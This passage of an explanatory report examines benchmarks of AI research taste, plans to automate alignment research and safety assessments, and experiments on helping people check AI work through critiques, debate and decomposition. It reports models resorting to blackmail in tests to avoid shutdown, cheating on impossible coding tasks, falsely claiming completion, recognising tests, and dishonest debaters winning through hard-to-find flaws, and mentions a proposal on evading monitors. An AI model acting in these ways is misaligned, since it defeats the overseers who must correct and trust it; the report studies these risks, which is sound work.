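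Although Opus 5.5 beat the experts, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that it "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". The company's internal measures also showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. These findings are compatible with the TasteVal result because a researcher's job includes much more than eight well-scored problems.

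### TASTE: predicting which proposals researchers prefer

TASTE, a benchmark from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, covers some of what TasteVal leaves out. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, and counted a choice as right if an experienced researcher had preferred the same proposal. A model therefore had to judge whether a problem was worth working on as well as whether the plan was sound.

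Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each of 45 research questions. One proposal would test whether an AI can evade a monitoring system more easily if it can observe details of that system, such as how long it takes to respond. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety then scored the proposals from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a typical idea from a language model and 5 meant one worthy of a full-time alignment researcher.

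Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured each researcher's agreement with the two in the other pair, who had not heard that pair's discussion, so any rise in agreement can't come from partners giving way to each other.

| Preferences included | Agreement with the other pair | Number of preferences |
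|---|---|---|
| Before discussion, any confidence | 53% | 370 |
| After discussion, any confidence | 49% | 353 |
| Before discussion, strong confidence | 59% | 76 |
| After discussion, strong confidence | 68% | 65 |
| After discussion, strong confidence, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% | 19 |

Discussion did not improve overall agreement, which went from 53% to 49%, when chance alone would give 50%. It helped only where researchers said afterwards that they were strongly confident, which was the case for fewer than a fifth of the preferences.

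The rows in the table all compare proposals written for the same question. To get enough pairs for a benchmark, Baig and colleagues also compared proposals written for different questions. They kept only confident preferences with a gap of at least two points and let no proposal appear more than ten times, which left 92 pairs. The other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal in 77% of these pairs. They used this figure as their estimate of human performance. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

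### How the models did

The best model, Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs. On its own, this score is weak evidence of skill. A model guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, and Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, so the best would probably have scored about 60% even if all of them had been guessing. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, and by the same amount when it had to score proposals one at a time, so it probably has some ability to recognise what these researchers like.

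Strong general ability does not seem to be enough to do well on TASTE. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the best models on general tests of AI agents, both scored near chance. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the benchmark can't reliably rank one model above another.

Some of the models' errors came from a bias towards proposals that answered the question more closely, rather than from ignorance. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. The instructions told both researchers and models to judge the quality of an idea, not how closely it answered the question, but the models often favoured the closer answer anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose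 by 17 percentage points. A better prompt may therefore close part of the gap between models and researchers.

The human score also came from researchers who had discussed their judgements, while the models had no such discussion. Commenters pointed this out on the version of *TASTE* posted to LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. One of the benchmark's authors replied that letting a model reason for longer was a better test than staging a discussion between copies of it, but conceded that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Nobody measured how one researcher working alone would do on the final 92 pairs. The 53% figure isn't a substitute, because it includes all the close calls that Baig and colleagues later removed.

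Another commenter objected that neither side had enough time. The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. The models wrote at most a few thousand words of reasoning and could not search the web. A laboratory deciding how to spend four months of two people's time would take longer, look up earlier work and perhaps run a small test. TASTE compares first impressions, and the ranking of people and models could change if both had a day.

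### What disagreement reveals about expertise

An initial agreement rate of 53% is some evidence against the view that alignment research depends on experts' taste, and that this taste is scarce. If experienced researchers can't agree on which proposal is better, a laboratory may gain little by asking one of them.

Agreement rates can understate researchers' accuracy, though. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and that all researchers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so with accuracy p they agree p² + (1 − p)² of the time. An agreement rate of 53% then implies an accuracy of 62%, a rate of 68% implies 80%, and a rate of 77% implies 87%. A modest advantage over guessing is hard to see in agreement rates but could be valuable to a laboratory that chooses between hundreds of proposals. If researchers make the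 same mistakes, as the physicists who believed in the aether did, their agreement overstates their accuracy.

The proposals were also unusually hard to tell apart, because one model had written them all and Baig and colleagues had already filtered out most of the weaker ones. Researchers gave 72% of proposals a 2 or a 3. They would surely have agreed more often if half the proposals had been clearly bad.

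Transcripts of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. More time or a good summary could fix both problems. In 23%, the largest category, they had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work on other models. In another 21%, they weighed a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success differently. Experiments can settle whether a technique works but not how to weigh importance against the chance of success, and even experts may continue to differ on that.

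Researchers agreed with one another mainly where they felt sure of the subject, which suggests that their expertise is real but narrow. Baig and colleagues recommend that future studies give people proposals only from their own specialities. The small sample makes these findings less certain. One researcher supplied the preferred answers for 38 of the 92 pairs, so a model's score depends heavily on how well it predicts that person's views. The others mostly shared those views, but all ten came from the same two research programmes and may have learned the same tastes there.

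### Measured outcomes and expert opinion

TASTE scores a choice by whether an expert likes it, so a model could do badly either because its judgement is poor or because it disagrees with researchers who are wrong, and the benchmark can't distinguish the two. TasteVal avoids this problem by using only questions that have a measurable answer and scoring a choice by what happens when someone carries it out.

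The benchmarks also differ in how much a model can learn as it goes. On TasteVal a model can try an idea, see a score and change course, while on TASTE it has to judge a plan without testing it. Human experts also struggled with this in the August contest, where researchers who never saw a score lost to agents that could keep experimenting.

The author who replied to comments on *TASTE* expects developers to build many more benchmarks with measurable outcomes and to improve their models on them. It is unknown whether this will also improve judgement where outcomes are hard to measure. The results so far are not encouraging, since Opus 5 (also called Opus 5.0) roughly matched the experts on TasteVal but scored near chance on TASTE.

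The personal blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* is more optimistic, citing a comparison between models and human researchers in which Claude Mythos scored 60%, where 50% would mean that the researchers' taste was no better than the model's. That result is hard to weigh without knowing who judged the choices and how they picked the cases. If most cases came from projects where a researcher had gone wrong, for example, even a mediocre model would often have suggested something better.

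### Do the proposals that experts prefer turn out better?

Baig and colleagues did not carry out the proposals, so TASTE can't show whether following the researchers' preferences would lead to better research. In TastyBench, Mahajan and colleagues used citations as an easily measured substitute for outcomes to test how well models rank papers. But papers also attract citations because their authors are famous or their subject is fashionable, so a model that could recognize fashionable subjects would seem to have good research taste.

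Two studies from outside alignment come closer to an answer, and experts did not do well in either. In *The ideation–execution gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned research idea about language models, written by either an expert or a 2024 model. Reviewers who saw only the ideas had rated the model's more highly. That advantage disappeared when reviewers saw the finished projects, because scores for the model's ideas fell further. The experts reading the proposals had evidently been impressed by qualities that didn't carry over to the finished work.

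*Predicting empirical AI research outcomes with language models* (2025), by Wen, Si and colleagues, tested how well experts in language processing and AI models could pick which of two published ideas had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. A model trained for the task was right on 64.4% of the same questions, although ordinary models of the time did no better than chance. This suggests that the skill can be learned from past results, and that years of research experience don't reliably teach it. But the test covered only which method would score higher, and experts may be much better at recognising which problems are worth solving.

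A direct test would be to carry out the proposals in TASTE, including the ones that researchers rejected. The proposals were modelled on projects for a four-month fellowship, with up to $15,000 a month for computing. Computing for all 50 could therefore cost up to $3 million, before paying anyone, though agents could now do much of the work for less. Someone would also have to judge which projects had been worth doing, since a clear negative result on an important question can be more useful than a success on a trivial one. Researchers who had not seen the original scores could do this, and they would at least know the results.

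## Safety assessments: what happens when experts cannot check the work

An overall safety assessment is a judgement, based on all the evidence, of how likely an AI system is to be safe. A laboratory that wrongly concludes its next model is safe may release a dangerous system and get no chance to correct the mistake, whereas backing the wrong research proposal wastes only a few months. One leading proposal for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is to have AI agents do more and more of the research behind each assessment, and eventually write the assessments too.

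### How each generation would certify the next

In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike reasoned that people might never solve the whole alignment problem themselves, but could aim to build an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. The system wouldn't need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more ideas at once. At the time, the field had more promising projects than people to pursue them, and such a system would let a laboratory turn computing power into research. People would need to recognise good proposals, perhaps with AI help, rather than come up with them.

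OpenAI adopted a version of this in July 2023. According to AXRP, its Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, gave itself four years to align superintelligence by building a trustworthy human-level automated researcher and using it to solve the rest of the problem. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* set a similar target in 2025 of AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that if people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build this lesser system, which would then do the remaining work much faster. People could still supervise it, perhaps by reviewing its work as it appeared and stepping in only when they saw a problem, so that reviewing would not hold up the research.

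Bowkis and colleagues describe the plan as a chain in which Agent 0 helps people assess Agent 1, Agent 1 helps them assess Agent 2, and so on. One wrong assessment can make the later ones unreliable, because an untrustworthy agent then joins the research team. If each assessment had an independent 99% chance of being right, ten in a row would all be right about 90% of the time. If each had a 95% chance, all ten would be right about 60% of the time.

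The chain also requires that Agent 0, its first link, is not scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of early 2025 were scheming, and *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for Anthropic's staff, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". Most of the dispute is about the later links.

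### The client who cannot judge the expert

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected earlier to delegating alignment research at all. He starts from a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The expert cannot convince the client that the request makes no sense. Wentworth argues that people who hand alignment research to an AI would be in the client's position, and that their own ignorance would be the main bottleneck.

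A client who knows nothing about a field has trouble even choosing an expert, because it takes some expertise to tell an expert from a confident fraud. Wentworth borrows an example from the programmer and investor Paul Graham, in which managers with bad taste can't fix an ugly product by hiring a great designer because they can't tell which designers are great. The same problem arises in training AI, where people who can't distinguish expert reasoning about alignment from a good imitation will sometimes reward the imitation.

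The client may also misunderstand what the expert has delivered. In Wentworth's example, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it proposed. The model produces the text most likely to follow such a question. A colleague with tools for examining the model's internals correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, and their boss decides to trust the answer. None of them notices that the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. Wentworth expects real mistakes of this kind to be subtler.

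Trial and error doesn't help a client who never notices the failure. A better interface might help. Pilots, for example, stopped confusing two identical levers once one of them had a small rubber wheel on it. But designing such an interface also takes expertise, because the designer has to know which mistakes to prevent. Wentworth therefore advises anyone who hopes to delegate alignment to learn more about it first, specifically about aligning systems much smarter than people. Even partial knowledge would make the client more likely to catch an error.

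Leike had already partly answered Wentworth's objection in a 2022 essay. If people cannot recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI help, they will not adopt one from a human researcher either. The objection is therefore a reason to keep doing some human research, but not to expect more from it. An early commenter on the essay similarly argued that working hard on alignment is a good way to learn how to automate it.

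In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike adds that alignment researchers could read and understand the work of a human-level automated researcher, because alignment research is "our domain of expertise". This is convincing for the code and experiments that fill most of their day, but much less so for the expertise Wentworth had in mind, which nobody has yet because nobody has had a much smarter system to study. Leike agrees that this later problem is unsolved and compares it to raising a score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

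### Judging what nobody can measure directly

Bowkis and colleagues think experts may not know enough to judge the research AI agents do for them. They set aside cases where agents sabotage the research or where it obviously fails. They worry that honest agents and careful people could together produce a safety assessment that is convincing but wrong.

They argue that a laboratory could directly measure whether a very capable model is safe only by putting it where it could do serious harm and seeing what happened. Researchers instead use proxies, such as honesty tests, examinations of the model's internals, and experiments on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave, and then have to judge how well the results apply to the real system. Chen and colleagues, whose agents reduced ten alignment failures, acknowledge that their evaluations are only proxies for misbehaviour in actual use.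 They also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Anyone using those gains in a safety assessment would have to guess whether they hold in actual use or after such training.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the judgement safety assessments require is a hard-to-supervise task, one on which people are systematically wrong. If so, human expertise is inadequate more than scarce, and it would not help a laboratory to hire more experts or save them for the most important decisions.

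They support this with cases from the history of science, such as the aether, in which whole fields backed bad ideas or rejected good ones. Those cases show that experts can be wrong together, but not how often alignment researchers make such shared mistakes. The fields in these cases also eventually discovered their errors.

Carlsmith replies that people can judge research by the process that produced it as well as by reading it. Someone who knows no string theory, for example, may trust a textbook because of its authors and reviewers. The two kinds of evidence usually work together. A detective believes a suspect's detailed, consistent alibi partly because most people couldn't invent one. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be weak evidence, because it could invent many such stories.

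This distinction also explains why work by an AI may need closer checking than equally good work by a colleague. Researchers usually have good reason to think a colleague is trying to get the right answer, but they need other evidence that an AI is. One source is interpretability, which might reveal what a model is trying to do. Another is the study of how models generalise. If people can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result to estimate how far to trust it on level 3.

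Bowkis and colleagues accept that this might work, but point out that nobody can confirm the last step, because people can't grade level 3. The weak-to-strong experiments had the same limit, since researchers could calculate performance gap recovered only where they knew the right answers. Training a model to predict the results of honesty tests can't make up for flaws in those tests, because the model learns to predict whatever they measure, even if they measure honesty badly.

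Evidence about the process is worth having even when it is no stronger than evidence about the output, because the two can mislead for different reasons.

### Ten tests with one blind spot

A laboratory will rarely have a single decisive experiment, so it has to combine many uncertain results. Suppose it runs ten tests, and an unsafe model would pass any one of them 30% of the time. If the tests are independent, an unsafe model passes all ten with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten share a blind spot that lets an unsafe model through every time. The probability becomes

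0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

The table adds two assumptions: before testing, the laboratory thought the model had a 20% chance of being unsafe, and a safe model always passes.

| Tests passed | Unsafe model passes all: independent tests | Unsafe model passes all: 5% chance of blind spot | Chance the model is unsafe: independent tests | Chance the model is unsafe: 5% chance of blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
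| 1 | 30% | 33.5% | 7.0% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.6% | 0.67% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 5.2% | 0.06% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 5.0% | 0.00015% | 1.2% |

A laboratory that assumed the tests were independent would put the remaining risk at about 1.5 in a million, when it is about 1.2%, or 1 in 80. It could make this mistake even if every test report was accurate. More tests of the same kind would hardly help, as the last two rows show. But adding one test that an unsafe model would pass only 30% of the time, even if the other ten had a blind spot, would cut the risk from 1.2% to about 0.4%.

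Experts may help most by noticing what the tests have in common, because ten passes look the same whether the model is safe or the tests share a flaw. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Papers can also share errors because closely related agents wrote them, or because the human reviewers have the same biases.

Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal that they tend to be wrong together. Suppose papers A and B each have a 50% chance of being wrong, independently, and C is wrong exactly when A and B are both right or both wrong. Knowing whether one paper is wrong then doesn't help predict whether any other one is. Yet all three are wrong 25% of the time, twice the 12.5% expected if they were fully independent. The pattern of shared errors can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training,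 every paper that assumed it couldn't fails at once.

An agent could pick out a few key papers to leave less to combine, but people would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent design a small set of new studies that capture what a large body of work has found. People could score the set by whether a second agent, seeing only those studies, could predict the conclusions of the original papers. People would have less to read, but any assumption that all the original papers shared would remain, since a good summary would reproduce it.

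Methods for supervising AI on hard tasks don't yet solve this either. Many split a question into parts that people can judge. In debate, for example, two AIs argue, and a person may need to settle only one disputed step. That suits a chain of deductions, in which one bad step is enough to refute the conclusion. But a safety assessment combines probabilities, and the total can be wrong even when every part is right. Engineers who certify other dangerous systems have tools for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues think these tools may help, though a map can include only the dependencies that somebody has thought of.

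Jacob Pfau, one of the paper's four authors, raised the problem with Leike in the comments on *Alignment is not solved*. Pfau argued that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and that research by one model or a few related ones would lose that protection. Leike agreed that this was a concern. He expects a period in which agents do most of the work while people still evaluate the important results, so people could notice errors the agents share and instruct them to avoid those errors. This works for errors that people can see, but not for those they have in common with the agents.

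### Why an AI's mistakes may be harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect undetected errors to be a worse problem with AI than with people. Because people make them too, such errors might be a reason to distrust any safety assessment.

Optimisation pressure seems to be the hardest problem to avoid. Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes the errors that people notice and leaves those they don't. For example, if reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones, training will remove a much larger share of the obvious errors.

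| Author | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 10 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| AI agent after training | 1 | 8 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

In this made-up case, the agent's work is better both before and after review. Bowkis and colleagues say that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than reviewed human research, but optimisation pressure alone doesn't imply that. It does make the remaining errors harder to estimate, and safety assessments depend on such estimates. A reviewer who is used to catching 55% of a colleague's errors and finds 2.5 in the agent's work will assume that about 2 are left, when there are really 6.5.

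Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested, or leave subtler clues that a model can detect but a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. This is probably the easiest of the five problems to reduce. Once someone has found such a mistake, it may be simple to check for, and another AI may be better than a person at finding it.

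The third reason is that agents with the same weights and training are likely to make the same mistakes, which raises the chance of a blind spot like the one in the table. The fourth is that agents can produce far more evidence than people can, which leaves reviewers less time for each paper and creates more ways for papers to depend on one another. A laboratory could ask for less but better research, though it would then lose some of the speed that made automation attractive.

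Finally, aligning a superintelligence may require arguments that people cannot follow at all. Leike's plan is meant to postpone this problem by using human-level AI researchers, whose work human researchers should be able to read. In his exchange with Pfau, he said that human-level automation doesn't require going far beyond human ability, and that a laboratory can collect training data from its own alignment researchers. Pfau replied that models may become too good in ways that people can't follow. An agent that does many papers' worth of research in a week will develop a sense of what is promising, as senior scientists do over decades, and may be no better than they are at explaining it. A laboratory would then have to let that sense guide the research or give up much of the productivity.

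Pfau and Leike also disagree about how much of the work needs careful judgement. Pfau says every long task is full of judgement calls, such as how to structure code and which results to plot, so nobody could check them all. Leike thinks most such calls "arguably don't matter that much". Researchers could test this by randomly changing small choices in a finished study and seeing how often the conclusion changes.

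Agents today often make crude errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed such a task in 29% of samples. People caught these errors because they knew the tasks were impossible. The figures don't measure how often people would miss cheating or false claims when they don't know the answer.

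### How far other sciences are a guide

Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because other fields share this problem. Companies that want AI to cure diseases or invent better products also need to evaluate its work, so they have strong reasons to learn how. He also thinks people have a good record of evaluating physics and biology, where they can run experiments or check the mathematics. Much of alignment research is similar, and in some ways easier, because researchers can examine every part of a model and repeat experiments at computer speed.

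His optimism has limits. Biologists can usually recover from a bad result, whereas a flaw in a safety assessment may be catastrophic. Developers may also automate AI research long before biology, so the lessons from biology could come too late. And he accepts that writing a safety assessment is partly conceptual work, since someone has to combine varied evidence without finding out afterwards whether they were right. People have a much weaker record at conceptual work, as the lasting disagreements in philosophy and politics suggest.

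Some readers thought Carlsmith had drawn the line between empirical and conceptual work in the wrong place. In a discussion of the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one commenter described finding two estimates of how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating both experiments would only have confirmed both numbers. The commenter thought one estimate relied on a hidden, mistaken assumption about what the experiment measured, and argued that finding such errors takes conceptual thought, even in an ordinary laboratory science. Carlsmith agreed, but replied that once an AI proposes such an explanation, people can design an experiment to test it.

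The commenter then argued that a person can usually check an AI's claim that a paper is missing something, but can't confirm that nothing is missing when the AI says "nope, looks good".

People can, however, measure how often an AI reviewer is right. Suppose half of all papers have a serious flaw, and the reviewer finds 70% of the flawed papers without raising false alarms. Of 100 papers, it will approve 65, of which 15 are flawed, so an approved paper has a 23% chance of being flawed. A laboratory could estimate the reviewer's detection rate by testing it on papers with planted flaws or papers that researchers later found to be wrong. But the reviewer may do worse on kinds of flaws that nobody has recognised. If it finds only 20% of those, and all the flaws are of that kind, 44% of the papers it approves will be flawed.

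Carlsmith's case for starting with empirical research depends on experiments like this. A laboratory that had automated empirical research could run many of them and use the results to improve how people judge conceptual work. For instance, it could keep recent findings in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities could use the model to reproduce them. It could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance let people find them. Researchers have begun to test AI-assisted checking, though mostly on questions far simpler than a safety assessment.

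### Whether alignment research gets safe feedback

Alignment research could still succeed if people and agents kept making mistakes but found them in time. Physics progressed despite the mistaken theory of the aether because experiments eventually contradicted it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks this protection, since the event that exposes a wrong assessment may be the disaster it was supposed to rule out.

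*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares this with the feedback available for making AI more capable. A developer can train a model to make money in a simulated market, then with a real trading account, then by running a company. Each step measures economic usefulness more directly and carries more legal and financial risk, but even an irresponsible company would survive several failures and learn from them. Alignment has no equivalent of the last step, because nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence and then adjust its training after the catastrophe.

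Automation could therefore speed up the development of dangerous systems more than the work of making them safe. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay made the same argument, adding that developers can always check capabilities against revenue in the end, while alignment depends on fallible human judgement. Carlsmith basically agreed. He thinks it very possible that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate, which is one reason he wants developers to be able to slow down.

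Developers can, however, get feedback safely from present models, and they have learned from it. Earlier models often resorted to blackmail in tests to avoid being shut down. Leike writes that a fairly simple set of training data and prompts reduced this behaviour to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. His team also found and removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise when it was in a test. The finished model recognised tests less often and behaved much better. He also notes that millions of people use the models every day and would notice many kinds of failure.

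Bowkis and colleagues say researchers can reliably test alignment methods on models weaker than people, but doubt that methods that work there will still work beyond human level. Whether the methods keep working depends partly on how much capability increases between generations. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, the first serious failures may be small enough to survive, and Leike expects safeguards to develop step by step along with the models. If capability increases in jumps, a method could work on nine generations and fail on the tenth without warning.

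### Institutions as the limit

The argument so far has assumed that a laboratory would act on a sound assessment if it had one. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that structural barriers are the main bottleneck in alignment research and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It criticises what it calls the "big" claim about automated alignment, which is that a lack of AI capability limits alignment research, so the research will speed up as models become more capable and more dangerous. Some researchers and forecasters have concluded from this claim that most alignment work will take place in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

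Independent review is one step that smarter agents may not speed up. Suppose a laboratory has nine months, an outside team needs six weeks to examine a safety assessment, and the laboratory needs another six to respond. That leaves time for three rounds of review. Agents that work ten times as fast will produce a longer report for each round, but there will still be three rounds unless the reviewers change how they work.

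Institutions also have to decide whom to believe. A commenter on the AI Security Institute note recalled that American army officers had to take the physicists' word that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Someone who understands an entire safety argument may be unable to explain it to the executive or minister who has to act on it. Separate specialists could each vouch for one part, but then nobody would be responsible for how the parts fit together, which is where correlated errors cause harm.

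The institutional argument adds to the argument about expertise more than it replaces it. An organisation with plenty of time and independence could still approve an unsafe model if its reviewers shared the developers' blind spot. But skilled reviewers can do little if they see the evidence only a week before the release. People could also start fixing the institutional problems now, without waiting for any research result.

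### What each side predicts

Much of this dispute is empirical. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, but the two positions imply different results for the tests that Bowkis and colleagues propose. One is to test people and agents on problems that only seem impossible to check. Some of these problems would be easy for a specialist to judge but hard for everyone else, so the specialist's answer could be treated as correct. Others would come from research completed after a model's training data ends. In another test, one team would use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team, with its own agents, would try to find them.

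| What to test | If the plan can work | If Bowkis and colleagues are right |
|---|---|---|
| Non-specialists judging research with AI help | They come close to specialists, even on how much a result matters | They improve on narrow points of fact but still misjudge how much a result matters |
| Errors hidden in a collection of papers | Human reviewers and agents miss different errors, and together find nearly all of them | They miss many of the same errors |
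| Agents forecasting sets of related events | Sets of events they call 95% likely happen about 95% of the time | Sets of events they call 95% likely happen much less often |
| Assessments of one generation, compared with how it behaves in use | Surprises are rare and minor | Surprises come in groups, when a shared assumption fails |

The first three tests don't require a dangerous model, and laboratories could run them before they automate much more of the research. Good results would not be conclusive, because the tests treat specialists' answers as correct and specialists can be wrong. Bad results would be more informative, because if people with AI help couldn't judge work that specialists find easy to judge, there would be little reason to trust them with work that no specialist can judge.

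The fourth test builds up a track record, but slowly. If ten assessments in a row were right, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% by the usual statistical standard. That figure assumes all ten were equally difficult, but the early ones would be easier because they would cover models that people could still check for themselves. A track record also cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. A laboratory that puts the chance that a model is unsafe at 1.2% still has to decide whether to release it, and knowing more about alignment than anyone else does not give its researchers the right to make that choice for everyone.

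## Experiments on helping people check AI work

A laboratory short of skilled checkers can give its existing checkers better help or train more people. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly on maths problems, factual claims and short programs. These have known answers, so the researchers could count how often people were right. Nobody can do that for the safety assessments that Bowkis and colleagues argue even experts may misjudge.

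Help works if people check AI work better with it than without it. But a laboratory also needs to know whether people with help do better than the AI alone. If they do worse, the laboratory could get more right answers by leaving people out. It might still want them involved, because a high test score is little evidence that an AI's answers are reliable when it is trying to mislead its overseers.

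### An AI that points out flaws

OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that it caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but also invented some. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so they were useful mainly for rejecting false alarms.

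Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested AI-written critiques on 32 graduates, most of whom labelled data for a living. The graduates answered hard multiple-choice maths questions from Chinese school examinations. They scored 44% alone, and the AI, a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, scored 63%. Graduates who saw two of the AI's solutions and its two critiques of them scored 70%.

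But graduates who saw the two solutions without any critiques already scored 69%. The difference would be one question on a test of 64, the size the study used elsewhere. Most of the gain apparently came from having two worked answers to compare. The critiques helped more on an English reading test with a smaller model, raising scores from 59% to 67%.

An AI critique can also bring reviewers' judgments closer together without making them more accurate. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper and scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have given all four readers the information they needed, or it may have anchored them to one opinion, and the trial is too small to show which.

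### A debate between two AIs

In a debate, two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. This should favour the truth if refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. In early trials, short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions, but debate beat advice from a single expert when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, adds that in OpenAI's early trials dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments with hard-to-find flaws.

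In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 non-experts for five versions of an experiment. Each person chose which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

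The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which gives a plausible range of about 47% to 68%. The group with the adviser also started ten points higher, so the final nine-point gap between the groups could be chance. An earlier study of COVID-19 claims, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that people judged better after a debate than after hearing one adviser, which makes a real benefit more likely.

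The people added nothing to accuracy, though. Five AI models, all weaker than the debaters, judged about 85% to 93% of the statements correctly before reading any debate. The statements were probably familiar to the models from their training data, but a new research result would not be.

Voting helped people more than discussion did. When Carro and colleagues combined small groups' judgements and gave confident members more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Groups that discussed the debate did no better afterwards. People who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but made up only 28% of the sample. A laboratory could accept these confident judgements and send the rest to specialists.

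Debate was less reliable with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%. That drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also gave some AI judges false beliefs about the topic and had panels of seven discuss each debate. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 17% of the time and a wrong one 9%. In panels of different models with different assigned personalities, they gave up a right answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28%. This supports the worry that copies of one model are poor at checking one another.

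### Dividing a judgement into smaller ones

A person who can't judge a whole answer may be able to judge parts of it. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using 191 questions that GPT-5-mini was least confident about. The model split each question into parts and proposed an answer to each part. People recruited online then answered the parts the model was unsure of, and the model combined everything into a final answer.

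On these hard questions, people alone were right 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%. Dividing the questions raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 on Humanity's Last Exam and 10 on factual questions that required searching. It made no difference on three tests of spotting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model divided up the subject of each conversation rather than the question of whether someone in it was being deceptive. The lack of improvement is discouraging for alignment, where deception is one of the main things people need to detect.

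The AI may also have contributed more to the gains than the people did, since they saw its proposed answers and left it to write the final one. In the same study, people given a simpler kind of help saw the AI's two most likely answers with explanations. They scored 38.3%, less than one question better than the AI alone on a 122-question test. Their accuracy rose by 17 points where the AI was right but did not rise significantly where it was wrong, so they were mostly adopting its correct answers rather than catching its mistakes.

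### Why the form of help matters

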